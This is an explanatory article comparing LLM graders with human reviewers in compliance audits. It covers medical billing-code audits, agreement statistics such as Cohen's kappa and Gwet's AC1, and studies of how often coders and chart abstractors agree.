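# How reliable are model-graded compliance audits compared with human reviewers

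## What a compliance audit checks and how agreement is measured

A compliance audit checks records, claims or systems against written rules and ends in a verdict such as pass or fail. Hospitals audit patient charts to see whether staff wrote down what policy requires. Insurers audit bills to see whether the medical record supports the charge, and some companies now audit AI systems to see whether they follow their own instructions. The reviewer, who makes the judgement, may be a certified coder, a nurse, a physician or a lawyer.

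Human review takes time. In *Developing and testing a nursing home end-of-life care chart audit tool*, Thompson, McClement and colleagues (2018) timed two auditors answering 27 questions about the care of dying residents, and a single chart took them 28 minutes on average. Large language models (LLMs), programs that generate text in reply to written instructions, can process the same documents much faster, and researchers have begun to test them as graders. A model grader, which many papers call an LLM judge, is a language model prompted to make the audit judgement.

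Model graders are usually measured against human reviewers. But two trained reviewers can read the same file and reach different verdicts, so when a model disagrees with a reviewer, either could be wrong. Most research comparing the two comes from health care, where audits are routine and payments depend on them.

### One claim from visit note to verdict

US physicians bill for patient visits using a visit-level code, officially called an evaluation and management (E/M) code, which indicates how demanding the visit was. For an office visit by an established patient (someone the practice has seen within the past three years), 99213 means a low level of medical decision making and 99214 means a moderate level, which pays more.

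The American Medical Association (AMA) publishes the rule behind the codes in *CPT® Evaluation and Management (E/M) Code and Guideline Changes* (2022). Decision making has four levels (straightforward, low, moderate and high) and three elements: the problems the physician addresses, the data the physician reviews, and the risk of managing the patient. To qualify for a level, a visit must meet or exceed it on two of the three elements. The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) tells coders to choose the highest level that at least two elements reach. A physician can instead choose the code by the total time spent on the day of the visit, and an AMA coding toolkit puts 99214 at 30 to 39 minutes.

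Suppose a physician sees a returning patient with stable high blood pressure, looks at one blood test, renews a prescription and bills 99214. One stable chronic illness is a problem of low complexity. One test result is too little data even for the low level, which requires two such items or an account from someone other than the patient. The AMA lists prescription drug management as an example of moderate risk. Only one element is moderate, so the note supports 99213 and the claim fails.

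Small changes to the note would reverse that verdict. The claim would pass if the note recorded a total of 32 minutes, or if the physician had also addressed the patient's stable diabetes, which would make two elements moderate. Even with the diabetes, the claim would fail if the reviewer decided that merely renewing the prescription did not count as managing the drug. AAPC, an association of medical coders, described a similar real claim from Medicare's 2014 audit period, when older coding rules applied. The physician had billed 99214 for a routine follow-up of a stable patient who needed no change in treatment, and the auditors found no justification for the code.

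One such check is the claim audit, which Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, carries out every year. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, tells physicians in *Evaluation and Management Services* (2026) that the record must support the level they bill, and that they may not choose the level by the volume of their notes. CMS draws a random sample of claims and gives each provider 45 days to send the records, according to its *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)*. The trade journal Urology Times reports that a doctor, nurse or certified coder then reads the records and puts any error into one of five categories: no documentation, insufficient documentation, medical necessity, incorrect coding or other.

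For each claim, the auditor therefore reports a verdict, a reason and an amount of money. CMS also extrapolates the error rate in the sample to all the payments that the sample represents. For fiscal year 2025, it estimated that 6.55% of payments in traditional Medicare, or $28.83 billion, were improper. In its *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026), CMS warns against reading such figures as a measure of fraud. For most improper payments across the agency's programmes, the documents were insufficient for the reviewer to tell whether the payment was proper.

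A verdict can thus depend on which documents the reviewer sees. HHS OIG, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, sought more documents on 136 claims that Medicare's reviewers had denied in the 2010 audit. After seeing the new documents, the reviewers reversed 46 of the denials in whole or in part.

The direction of an error matters too, and a plain count of failures doesn't show it. HHS's *2025 Medicare Fee-for-Service Supplemental Improper Payment Data* (2025) lists 120 sampled claims for established-patient office visits in which the record supported a lower level than the physician had billed, and only 7 in which it supported a higher one.

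### Extraction, coding and judgement

The reviewer of the blood-pressure claim does three kinds of work. The first is extraction, which here means counting the illnesses and test results in the note. Researchers call extraction "chart abstraction" when its purpose is to answer fixed questions about a medical record. The second is coding, which turns those facts into the code 99213. The third is the audit judgement, which is deciding that the bill for 99214 breaks the rule.

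Studies often mix these tasks or report one under the name of another, but success at one does not guarantee success at the others. A grader can extract every fact correctly and then misapply the two-of-three rule. It can also overlook the blood test and still reach 99213, because the test does not affect the code in this case.

Thompson and colleagues designed their nursing-home audit to rely mostly on extraction. Their auditors noted whether the chart documented an item of care, and left the people who received the results to judge whether the care was acceptable. On the 18 charts that both auditors read, they agreed every time on whether the resident had a health care directive, but only 61% of the time on whether the resident had a fever. Most disagreements arose where the auditors had to interpret a note. For example, staff had often given hydromorphone, an opioid, for "comfort", and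 the chart did not show whether the resident had been in pain.

In *A prospective evaluation of inter-rater agreement of routine medical records audits*, Mafra, Miraglia and colleagues (2020) followed a board of 24 physicians, nurses and physiotherapists at a public hospital in São Paulo who rated parts of the medical record as adequate or inadequate. The board had agreed on its criteria in meetings. Diagnostic testing, for instance, was adequate only if someone had copied the results into the record, and a tick beside the test was not enough. Reviewers of the same record agreed fully on 71.2% of 1,884 items, and the odds of full agreement were 27% lower when at least one of them had missed the review meeting. Reviewers evidently could still interpret the written criteria differently, and discussion could reduce those differences.

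### How a model grader works

A model grader receives a record, a rubric of written criteria and a prompt. The prompt gives the other instructions, such as what the task is, how to treat missing evidence and what form the answer should take. For the blood-pressure claim, the record would be the visit note and the bill, and one line of the rubric might be "Does the note document two or more stable chronic illnesses?" The model writes a short reason and a verdict for each line, and ordinary software can then combine the verdicts into a pass, a fail or a score.

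In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) used this arrangement to check whether two AI writing applications for human-resources work followed their own instructions. One language model turned each application's instructions into yes-or-no questions, which human experts checked. Another model, the grader, read the application's output and wrote a justification and an answer for each question. The grader had no correct answers to consult. Each run's score was the share of yes answers.

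Both the verdict and the justification are text that the model generates. The justification can help a person check the verdict against the record, but it doesn't prove that the model reached the verdict by that reasoning. Developers often revise the instructions, the examples or the threshold for a failure until the model's verdicts come closer to those of human reviewers, a process called prompt calibration. To know whether it has worked, they need a way to measure agreement.

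### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of cases on which two graders give the same verdict. Imagine that two reviewers audit the same 100 claims, with these results:

| | Reviewer B passes | Reviewer B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A passes | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| Reviewer A fails | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

The two reviewers agree on 92 claims, so percent agreement is 92%. Much of that agreement could be due to chance. Each reviewer passes 94% of the claims. If they both passed claims at random at that rate, they would both pass a claim 88.36% of the time (0.94 × 0.94) and both fail it 0.36% of the time (0.06 × 0.06), so they would agree on 88.72% of claims.

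Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a fraction of the most that was possible beyond chance:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the two reviewers, kappa is (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.29. That is only "fair" on a widely used scale by the statisticians Landis and Koch.

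Kappa is low here largely because violations are rare. If the reviewers had both passed 46 claims, both failed 46 and disagreed on the same 8, percent agreement would still be 92%, but chance agreement would fall to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.84. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) calls this the paradox of Cohen's kappa. For the same reason, *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) advises against comparing kappa values from different studies except in broad terms. A kappa of 0.5 in an audit with few violations may reflect more careful reading than a kappa of 0.6 in an audit with many.

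Kappa is also imprecise when one verdict is rare. Even with 100 claims, the usual large-sample formula gives a 95% confidence interval of just below 0 to about 0.65 for the reviewers' kappa of 0.29.

### Gwet's AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a coefficient, AC1, with the same form as kappa and a different chance term. For pass-or-fail verdicts the term is:

Pe = 2 × π × (1 − π)

Here π is the share of passes, averaged over the graders. For more than two categories, *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy* gives Pe as the sum of π × (1 − π) over all categories, divided by the number of categories minus one. For the 100 claims, π is 0.94, so Pe is 0.1128 and AC1 is (0.92 − 0.1128) / (1 − 0.1128), or about 0.91.

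Kappa and AC1 differ so much because they rest on different assumptions about chance agreement. Under kappa, every verdict could have been a random draw at the grader's usual pass rate, so a high pass rate means a lot of chance agreement. Under AC1, graders agree by chance only on cases where they are uncertain, and a high pass rate is taken as a sign that few cases are uncertain. The verdicts alone cannot show which assumption fits, because a reviewer who reads every claim and finds 94 sound may record the same number of passes as one who passes claims out of habit.

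*A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013) found the same gap in real data on personality disorders, some of them rare among the patients. For one pair of raters judging dependent personality disorder, kappa was 0 and AC1 was 0.89. Across the disorders, AC1 stayed close to percent agreement, while kappa varied with how common the disorder was.

Several auditing studies have chosen other measures over kappa for these reasons. Thompson and colleagues reported percent agreement because skewed answers lower kappa, and Mafra and colleagues reported both percent agreement and AC1. Shergadwala made the same choice for a model grader, partly because kappa can be undefined when a grader gives one answer on every run. Shergadwala interpreted AC1 using the Landis and Koch scale, which labels values above 0.81 "almost perfect". Geijer and colleagues consider the scale inappropriate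 for AC1, and the 100 claims support their view, since the same verdicts would be "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1.

### Levels, scores and larger panels

Visit-level codes have an order, which plain kappa ignores. A split between 99213 and 99214 counts as heavily as one between 99212 and 99215. Weighted kappa corrects this by giving each disagreement a weight that grows with the distance between the codes:

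weighted kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement / weighted disagreement expected by chance)

A one-level difference counts 1 under both linear and quadratic weights, while a three-level difference counts 3 under linear weights and 9 under quadratic weights. Weighted kappa can therefore be high even when many ratings differ by one level, and the blood-pressure claim was only one level away from a pass.

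Krippendorff's alpha is also 1 minus observed disagreement over expected disagreement, but its expected disagreement is calculated from all the graders' pooled verdicts. It works with two or more graders, any type of scale and incomplete data. For the 100 claims, alpha is 0.29, as low as kappa. Alpha does not separate systematic bias from random error, a weakness that Geijer and colleagues list and that matters for audits. A grader who always leans towards higher codes and a grader who errs in both directions can end up with similar values.

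The intraclass correlation suits numerical scores, such as the percentage of a rubric's criteria that a record meets. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between records rather than from differences between graders or random error. Geijer and colleagues warn that readers cannot interpret a value without knowing which version of the correlation produced it. Some versions measure consistency and others measure absolute agreement. If one reviewer assigns levels 2, 3 and 4 to three visits and another assigns 3, 4 and 5, the consistency version is 1, because the reviewers rank and space the visits identically, but the absolute-agreement version is 0.67. A claim audit needs absolute agreement because every visit costs more under the second reviewer's codes.

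The concordance correlation is another measure for paired scores that falls when one grader runs higher than the other:

concordance = 2 × covariance / (variance of A + variance of B + squared difference between the two means)

The two reviewers' levels would have an ordinary correlation of 1, but their concordance correlation is lower because their means are one level apart.

### Consistency and correctness

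Each of these coefficients compares two sets of verdicts. It measures agreement between graders if the sets come from different graders, or one grader's consistency over time if that grader judged the same cases twice. Measuring correctness requires a reference standard, the answer that evaluators treat as right, which is often an expert consensus.

A grader can consistently reach the same verdict and still be wrong, or give different reasons for it from run to run. In Shergadwala's repeated runs, the model graders' verdicts matched more than 99% of the time. But for instructions that required counting words, the most common justification appeared in as few as 19% of runs, because the graders kept producing different counts.

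Two rates describe correctness in an audit. The miss rate is the share of true violations that a grader passes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of compliant cases that a grader flags. Medical papers usually report the complements of these rates, sensitivity and specificity.

Agreement between the two reviewers is little help in estimating how often either one misses violations or raises false alarms. Suppose an expert panel re-examines the 100 claims and finds that the violations are exactly the ten claims that at least one reviewer failed. Each reviewer then missed 4 of 10 violations and raised no false alarms. If the only violations were instead the two claims that both reviewers failed, neither reviewer missed any, and each wrongly flagged 4 of 98 compliant claims. Percent agreement, kappa and AC1 are the same in both cases. They would also stay the same if the panel found more violations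 among the 90 claims that both reviewers passed.

Two hypothetical model graders illustrate how the figures behave when Reviewer A's verdicts are the reference standard. The first passes every claim. The second is strict and catches 5 of the 6 violations, but it also flags 7 claims that Reviewer A passed.

| Compared with Reviewer A | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
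|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer B | 92% | 0.29 | 0.91 | 67% (4 of 6) | 4% (4 of 94) |
| Grader that passes every claim | 94% | 0 | 0.94 | 100% (6 of 6) | 0% (0 of 94) |
| Strict grader | 92% | 0.52 | 0.90 | 17% (1 of 6) | 7% (7 of 94) |

The grader that passes every claim finds no violations, yet it has the highest percent agreement and the highest AC1 of the three. It would also agree with Reviewer B 94% of the time. When violations are rare, kappa scores careful reviewers too low. AC1 avoids this problem, but it then also gives a high score to a grader that checks nothing. Kappa gives that grader a low score, but it does not separate misses, where the insurer pays an improper bill, from false alarms, where a provider has to defend a proper one.

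Geijer and colleagues suggest reporting two or more indicators, and note that a level of agreement sufficient in one setting may be insufficient in another. Much depends on the audit's purpose. Reviewer B would report the same 6% error rate as Reviewer A, even though they failed only two of the same claims. That may be good enough for a national estimate, where opposite mistakes cancel out, but not for demanding that a particular physician repay a particular bill. The strict grader finds more of the violations, but would give an error rate of 12%, twice Reviewer A's, unless the auditor corrected for its mistakes.

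The strict grader's results also depend on the accuracy of the reference standard. If Reviewer A overlooked some violations, some of the false alarms in the table would be correct findings. The miss rate of 1 in 6 is a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 56%. At a violation rate of 6%, an evaluator would have to audit about 1,700 randomly chosen claims to find 100 violations for testing a grader.

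## Professional coders grading the same office visits

Professional coders are the natural standard for a model that grades visit-level codes, so it matters how often they agree with one another. In several studies, two or more human reviewers coded the same notes, and in most of these studies two reviewers chose the same code for roughly half of the visits. Nearly all of the studies used rules that Medicare has since replaced.

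### How coders chose a level before and after 2021

From 1992 until the recent revisions, a visit's level depended mainly on three components: the history the physician took, the physical examination and the medical decision making. The Health Care Financing Administration (HCFA), now CMS, explained how to grade them in the *1995 Documentation Guidelines for Evaluation and Management Services* (1995). Each component had four grades, and coders graded the history and the examination largely by counting. One to three details of the present illness, such as its location or duration, counted as "brief", and four or more counted as "extended". A "complete" review of symptoms covered at least ten body systems, and a general multi-system examination covered at least 8 of 12 organ systems. Decision making already had a two-of-three rule much like today's.

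To qualify for a given level, a new patient's visit had to reach it on all three components, but an established patient's visit had to reach it on only two, according to ICD10monitor's *Medical Decision-Making the only Component for 2021 Office and Ambulatory Services*.

For most of this period two sets of guidelines were in force. HCFA wrote the second, more detailed set in 1997 because, as Green recounts in *HCFA's E/M Documentation Guidelines*, specialists could rarely get credit under the 1995 set for a thorough examination of a single organ system. Many physicians found the new set too complicated. In April 1998 HCFA told Medicare's contractors to review records under both sets, and let physicians use whichever suited them. That instruction still applied in November 2005, according to CMS's *Documentation Guidelines for E&M Services*. A reviewer who applied only one set could therefore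 reach a lower code than a colleague who tried both.

After the 2021 revision, history, examination and the item tallies that went with them no longer counted towards the level of an office visit, as the AAFP explains. Physicians could choose a code by decision making or by total time, and the lowest code for new patients, 99201, was removed. The revision also removed ambiguous words such as "mild" and defined some terms that coders had previously had to interpret, according to training slides from CaroMont Health.

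In 2023 the AMA extended the new approach to hospital, emergency, nursing-home and home visits (American College of Cardiology, *Overview of Changes For CPT E/M Codes Starting in 2023*, 2022). Emergency visits are an exception to the choice between decision making and time, because only decision making sets their level (McKenzie, *2023 AMA CPT Documentation Guideline Changes for ED E/M Codes 99281-99285*, 2023).

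### How often reviewers chose the same code

In the largest survey of coders, from 2002, King and colleagues mailed six hypothetical office notes to 300 certified coding specialists chosen at random from a professional association's members, and 136 replied. According to PsychiatryOnline, they agreed on the code 58.7% of the time, and agreement on individual notes ranged from 50% to 70%. The coders averaged 10.9 years of experience.

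In an earlier pilot with more experienced coders, King, Lipsky and Sharp (2000, *Current Procedural Terminology Coding*) sent six notes to five experts, who each had at least 12 years of experience and had taught coding. The five agreed unanimously on one note, split four to one on four notes, and split three to two on the last.

Zuber, Rhody and colleagues (2000), in *Variability in Code Selection Using the 1995 and 1998 HCFA Documentation Guidelines*, used real records instead. They collected 1,069 charts of established patients from five private family practices. A senior physician, a trainee physician and a professional coder each read every chart and coded it twice, once under the 1995 guidelines and once under a set that HCFA had proposed in 1998. All three chose the same code for 31.0% of charts under the 1995 guidelines and 44.3% under the 1998 proposal. (The body of the paper gives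 slightly lower figures, 30.4% and 42.5%.)

These percentages measure different things. Three reviewers are less likely to be unanimous than two are to match, and the 58.7% in the national survey appears to be the share of coders who chose the most common code. The last column of the table converts each result to the chance that two randomly chosen reviewers would match on the same note. For Zuber's charts, the column gives a range because that chance depends on how often only two of the three reviewers agreed.

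| Study | Reviewers and notes | Agreement as reported | Two reviewers match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot by King and colleagues | 5 expert coders, 6 hypothetical notes | Unanimous on 1 of 6 notes | 63% |
| National survey reported by PsychiatryOnline | 136 coders, 6 hypothetical notes | 58.7% | At most about 53% |
| Zuber and colleagues, 1995 guidelines | 2 physicians and 1 coder per chart, 1,069 charts | 31.0% unanimous | 31% to 54% |
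| Zuber and colleagues, 1998 proposal | The same | 44.3% unanimous | 44% to 63% |

Agreement was no better on emergency charts. Bentley, Wilson and colleagues (2002) ran three trials at the William Beaumont Hospital System in Michigan, two comparing different coding agencies and one within a single agency. Agreement between the agencies was only "poor to fair", according to Relias Media's *The Documentation-Coding Connection*. The agencies also produced significantly different mixes of codes, a difference the researchers called "startling and disturbing". If the agencies had made only random errors in both directions, their mixes should have been similar. The hospital's income, and any error rate an auditor extrapolated, would therefore depend on which agency did the coding.

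*A Reliable Billing Method for Internal Medicine Resident Clinics* found much higher agreement. Three coding specialists used a form built on Medicare's billing standards to grade 100 randomly selected notes from a clinic staffed by trainee physicians. Kappa for the components of the code ranged from 0.76 for the examination to 0.94 for the diagnosis, but these values don't measure agreement on the final code. A shared form also doesn't guarantee agreement, since Zuber's reviewers still disagreed after receiving worksheets, two training sessions and a practice audit.

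### Which way the errors ran

In the national survey, coders who departed from the most common code more often chose a lower one. This tendency was stronger for established patients but reversed for new patients, for whom coders more often chose a higher code. King and colleagues suggested that both physicians and coders see new patients as more work and so choose higher codes, even though the rules required more documentation for new patients at the same level.

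Physicians showed the same pattern more strongly. *Accuracy of CPT Evaluation and Management Coding by Family Physicians* (King, Sharp and Lipsky, 2001) compared the codes chosen by 205 Illinois family physicians with the majority verdict of five expert coders. For established patients, the physicians matched the experts 52% of the time, coded too low 33% of the time and coded too high 16% of the time. For new patients, they matched only 17% of the time and coded too high 82% of the time. The new-patient result probably overstates the bias, because the experts had put all three new-patient notes at one of the two lowest levels, which left little room to code too low.

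Other studies of physicians' bills also found more undercoding than overcoding:

- When Zuber's reviewers disagreed with the billed code, the note supported a higher code four times as often as it fell short.
- The three specialists in the trainee clinic judged that 55% of visits were underbilled, by $45.26 on average, and 18% overbilled, by $51.29. The clinic lost about $16 per visit on balance.
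- Young, Holder and colleagues (2019), in *Coding Family Medicine Residency Clinic Visits, 99213 or 99214*, found that Texas training clinics had billed a lower code for 476 of the 660 visits that qualified for 99214, its new-patient equivalent or higher. They found only 16 overcoded visits. A Medicare rule explains part of the gap, since it caps the code when a trainee sees the patient without the supervising physician.

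Medicare's own auditors, by contrast, find far more established-patient visits coded too high than too low. The research studied different physicians, mostly family doctors and trainees, and the rules have also changed. According to ICD10monitor's article, meeting the top criteria for history and examination was not very difficult under the old rules. A thorough note could therefore support a higher code than the physician thought the visit deserved. Since 2021, a long history and a full examination have no longer raised the level.

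### Are the auditors unreliable?

King told PsychiatryOnline that the survey raised the question of whether anyone should be audited. That goes further than the evidence, partly because of the survey's method. Chester Schmidt, who chaired the American Psychiatric Association's committee on codes and reimbursement, noted that fewer than half of the coders had replied and that the published paper did not include the notes. He added that people who receive a task by post do not all understand the instructions the same way. The coders who replied may not have been typical, although people who volunteer for a coding exercise are perhaps more likely to be good at coding than bad at it.

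Zuber's reviewers trained together and still disagreed, so the mail format can't fully explain the disagreement. Inexperience can't fully explain it either, because Zuber and colleagues found no statistical difference in how often senior physicians, with 23.3 years of coding experience, and trainees, with 2.3 years, agreed with the billed code.

Reviewers in these studies also could not ask the physician what an unclear entry meant, as a coder working for a practice often can. Zuber's reviewers could not use the rest of the chart unless the visit note referred to it, so they often had to ignore relevant facts they saw on medication lists or vital-signs sheets. This restriction helps explain why they disagreed with the physicians, who knew what had happened during the visit. It explains less of the disagreement among the reviewers, who all had the same note, though asking the physician might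 have settled some of those cases. A model grader that works from the note alone has the same limitations.

Most of the disagreements were small, though even a one-level difference can turn a pass into a fail. In the pilot, every expert's code was within one level of every other's, and in the Illinois study only 3% of the physicians' codes for established patients were more than one level from the experts' choice. But Green cites Medicare's inspector general as saying that well-intentioned physicians often code identical services as much as two levels apart.

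Choosing a code is harder than auditing one, however. If one reviewer thinks a note supports 99213 and another thinks it supports 99214, both will pass a bill for 99213 in an audit that looks only for overbilling. Zuber's data allow a rough check, because physicians had billed 99213 for 69.5% of the visits. These are the shares of those bills for which each group found too little documentation:

| Reviewers | 1995 guidelines | 1998 proposal |
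|---|---|---|
| Senior physicians | 7.3% | 9.0% |
| Trainee physicians | 18.7% | 16.4% |
| Professional coders | 17.1% | 4.4% |

All three groups would have passed most of the bills, so reviewers would disagree about verdicts less often than the low agreement on codes suggests. Still, the professional coders would have failed more than twice as many bills as the senior physicians under the 1995 guidelines, and about half as many under the 1998 proposal. An insurer extrapolating from these charts would have demanded very different sums depending on which group it hired.

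Coders can also agree on a code but disagree about the reasons for it. All five experts in the pilot gave one new patient's visit the code 99202, but their grades for the history ranged from the lowest to the highest. Two of them called the decision making straightforward, and three called it moderate, two levels higher. Under the definitions of the time, two of the five had graded either the history or the examination too low for 99202, so their own grades supported only 99201. King and colleagues suspected that the experts were judging the intensity of the visit as a whole. If so, a coder's written rationale, like a model grader's, does not always show how the coder chose the code.

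People agree much more when someone else has already gathered the facts. In the Texas study, observers sat in on 850 visits and recorded details such as the number of problems the physician addressed and the tests and prescriptions ordered. Three physicians, none of them certified coders, then worked independently from these data, and all three chose the same code for 93% of visits. Young and colleagues noted that this was better agreement than professional coders had reached in earlier studies. The physicians had an easier task, because they only had to choose the highest reasonable code and did not have to check whether the note documented everything. Even so, the result suggests that much of the disagreement elsewhere came from reading the notes and counting what was in them.

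### What the wording of the rules changes

The rise from 31.0% to 44.3% in Zuber's study is the most direct evidence that wording affects agreement, since the same people read the same charts under both sets of rules. Clearer wording may not explain the whole increase, because the 1998 proposal also dropped one of the four grades of decision making and changed how reviewers counted examination items. The share of examinations they graded as "detailed" fell from 68.6% to 2%. With fewer grades to choose from, and nearly every examination below "detailed", reviewers would agree more often by chance. The new wording also changed which grades they gave, and they found moderate decision making six times as often as under the 1995 guidelines.

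The 2021 revision removed a large source of disagreement by ending the counting of history and examination items. But the pilot's experts had also disagreed about decision making on all six notes. Under the old rules, an established patient's history and examination could determine the code even if reviewers disagreed about the decision making. Now reviewers who disagree about decision making also disagree about the code, unless the physician bills by time.

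Coders also still have to make some of the same judgement calls under the new wording. In the 1995 table of risk, a chronic illness with a "mild exacerbation" counted as moderate risk. In the 2024 table, any exacerbation makes the problem moderate and a "severe" one makes it high, so the coder no longer has to identify mild exacerbations but must still decide whether one is severe. In March 2023 the AMA also added to its new definitions of "independent interpretation" and "appropriate source", both of which affect the data element, and backdated the changes to 1 January, as Kyles (2023) reported in *AMA updates two data definitions, hints at changes in 2024 and beyond*.

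### Agreement under the current rules

Very few studies have measured agreement between coders since 2021. Most recent work compares clinicians with a single auditor or coding department, or does not measure agreement at all. For example, in *Healthcare Provider Feedback Improves Outpatient E/M Billing and Coding in Otolaryngology Clinics*, the University of Utah's billing department checked its own clinicians' codes under the 2021 rules, with no second auditor. *Teaching the New Ways* (Zapolsky, Cardell and colleagues, 2024) found that emergency physicians billed the highest level more often after training in the 2023 rules, but did not test whether two coders would have agreed with those bills. A Canadian study, *Assessing the reliability of pediatric emergency medicine billing code assignment*, found 68.7% agreement between physicians and a billing auditor on 150 charts, under a different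 system of codes.

The only direct comparison under the current US rules appears to come from a software company, Oracle Health. *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (Nassar, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding model built there. To develop the model, the team had an in-house expert recode 117 real outpatient visits that a professional coder had already coded for billing. The two coders agreed on 52 visits, or 44%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 53%.

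That result is no better than those from 2000 and 2002, but it is weak evidence that the new rules failed to help, because it comes from one expert and one company's data. The two reviewers also did different tasks. The professional coder had confirmed or corrected the physician's choice, while the expert graded each element of decision making and wrote a justification for it. The sample also included preventive check-ups, whose code depends on the patient's age and not on decision making, so some disagreements may have been about the type of visit.

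Nassar and colleagues used the expert's codes as the reference standard for their model. A model that reproduced those codes perfectly on the 117 visits would have scored 44% against the professional coder whose codes went on the bills.

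## Clinicians and abstractors reading the same charts

To choose a billing level, a reviewer has to find facts in the chart and grade them. Reviewers agree much more often when they only have to record whether a chart contains a given fact than when they have to decide whether the care was good enough.

### Recording what a chart contains

*Examining intra-rater and inter-rater response agreement* (To, Estrabillo and colleagues, 2008) measured how consistently ten abstractors read patients' charts at 15 clinics for an asthma care programme in Ontario. Their form had 33 items in six categories, and they marked each item only as documented or not documented.

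To check consistency over time, the abstractors recoded 110 randomly chosen charts without seeing their earlier answers. The two sets matched on 93% of items, with a kappa of 0.81. Some sites had changed staff in between, so some of these comparisons are between two different people. To compare abstractors without moving confidential charts between clinics, the researchers wrote eight fictitious charts and sent them to all ten. An experienced abstractor from outside the study coded the same charts to provide the reference standard. Agreement between abstractors was 88%, with a kappa of 0.75.

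| Category | Kappa over time | Kappa between abstractors | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical assessment | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Asthma control | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Spirometry (breathing tests) | 0.84 | – | – | 0.99 |
| Asthma education | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Referrals | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Medication side effects | 0.51 | – | – | 0.94 |
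| All items | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

The dashes mark values that the researchers could not calculate because nearly all the answers were the same. Physical assessment covers items such as temperature and weight. The lowest kappas were for education, referrals and side effects, which appeared in the charts as free text. For side effects, the low kappa is partly due to the paradox of kappa, since the abstractors' two sets of answers matched 94% of the time. The disagreement on asthma education is more clearly real, since different abstractors agreed on only 76% of those items, and on one of them only 54% of the time.

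For an audit, the last two columns have to be swapped. Sensitivity here is the share of documented items that the abstractors found, but if a rule requires clinics to document asthma education, the violation is a missing entry. The specificity of 0.77 means that abstractors credited the clinic with education in 23% of the cases where the reference abstractor found none, so they missed 23% of the violations. They also raised false alarms in 13% of the cases where education was documented. Over all items, the miss rate is 11% and the false-alarm rate is 9%.

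Agreement varied more across pairs of abstractors, where kappa ranged from 0.56 to 0.90, than across the eight fictitious charts, where it ranged from 0.69 to 0.78.

Very detailed instructions can remove most of this disagreement. In *Medical Marijuana Documentation Practices in Patient Electronic Health Records*, Beiler, Chopra and colleagues (2024) had reviewers at Geisinger, a Pennsylvania health system, fill in 61 fields about each patient's use of medical marijuana. The reviewers followed an illustrated manual that listed where in the record to look for each answer and which answers they could give. The team tested the manual on five records and rewrote it wherever the reviewers' answers differed. A third reviewer then repeated 30 reviews without seeing the first set of answers, and the two sets matched on 98% of fields, with a kappa of 0.97. A review took 17.7 minutes on average, and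 the team considered the method feasible for people with little medical background.

That kappa somewhat overstates the agreement. Thirteen of the fields determined whether the reviewer filled in or skipped whole groups of later ones, and when both reviewers skipped a group, every empty field in it counted as an agreement. Agreement on those 13 fields alone was 95.9%. The third reviewer was also the paper's first author, and someone new to the manual might have agreed less often. Even so, few other chart reviews report agreement nearly as high.

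The São Paulo hospital board studied by Mafra and colleagues had a vaguer task, because it rated entries as adequate or inadequate. Its members audited 13% of each month's discharges. Every three months from July 2015 to April 2016, two or three members of the same profession also independently rated the same records, for a total of 239 records. They agreed most about the patient's chief complaint and least about secondary diagnoses. Mafra and colleagues plotted AC1 for each item but didn't list the values. AC1 was slightly lower than percent agreement throughout and followed the same trend over time.

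The odds of full agreement rose by about 17% from one round to the next, which would take agreement from 67% to about 70%. The board's regular meetings may explain the rise, although the study had no comparison group. Better records don't explain it, since the board rated 73.3% of entries adequate in the first round and 72.1% in the last. Missing a meeting had the largest effect on diagnostic tests, lowering the odds of agreement by 61%. A member who missed the discussion could not easily have guessed the board's rule that a tick was not enough.

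Small changes in a question can affect agreement as much as the instructions do. In the study by Thompson and colleagues, the two nursing-home auditors agreed on 17 of 18 charts about whether staff had assessed the resident's pain, but on only 13 about whether the resident was in pain.

### Judging negligence and preventable deaths

In the Harvard Medical Practice Study, physicians made harder judgements about patients treated in 51 New York hospitals in 1984. *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients* (Brennan, Leape and colleagues, 1991) defined an adverse event as an injury that was caused by medical management rather than the disease and that prolonged the stay or left the patient disabled at discharge. It defined negligence as care below the standard expected of physicians in their community.

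Nurses and records analysts screened about 30,000 records, and two physicians independently read each of the 7,743 records that went on to the second stage. The physicians rated their confidence that an adverse event had occurred and that it was due to negligence. A case counted if the average rating was at least 4 out of 6. To test the method, a second team repeated the review of 318 records at two hospitals:

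| Judgement | Both reviews found it | Only one did | Neither did | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse event | 35 | 34 | 249 | 89% | 0.61 |
| Negligence | 4 | 21 | 293 | 93% | 0.24 |

At least one of the two reviews found negligence in 25 records, but both found it in only four. Because negligence was so rarely found, percent agreement still makes it look easier to judge than adverse events. So does AC1, which works out at 0.93 for negligence and 0.85 for adverse events.

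Brennan and colleagues pointed out that the two reviews found similar totals, 13 and 16 negligent cases, so the statewide rate could still be about right. Kappa rose to 0.49 when they counted any evidence of negligence instead of requiring confidence above 50%. The physicians apparently often noticed the same problems but disagreed about how serious they were. Only two teams took part, so the results may partly reflect those particular physicians.

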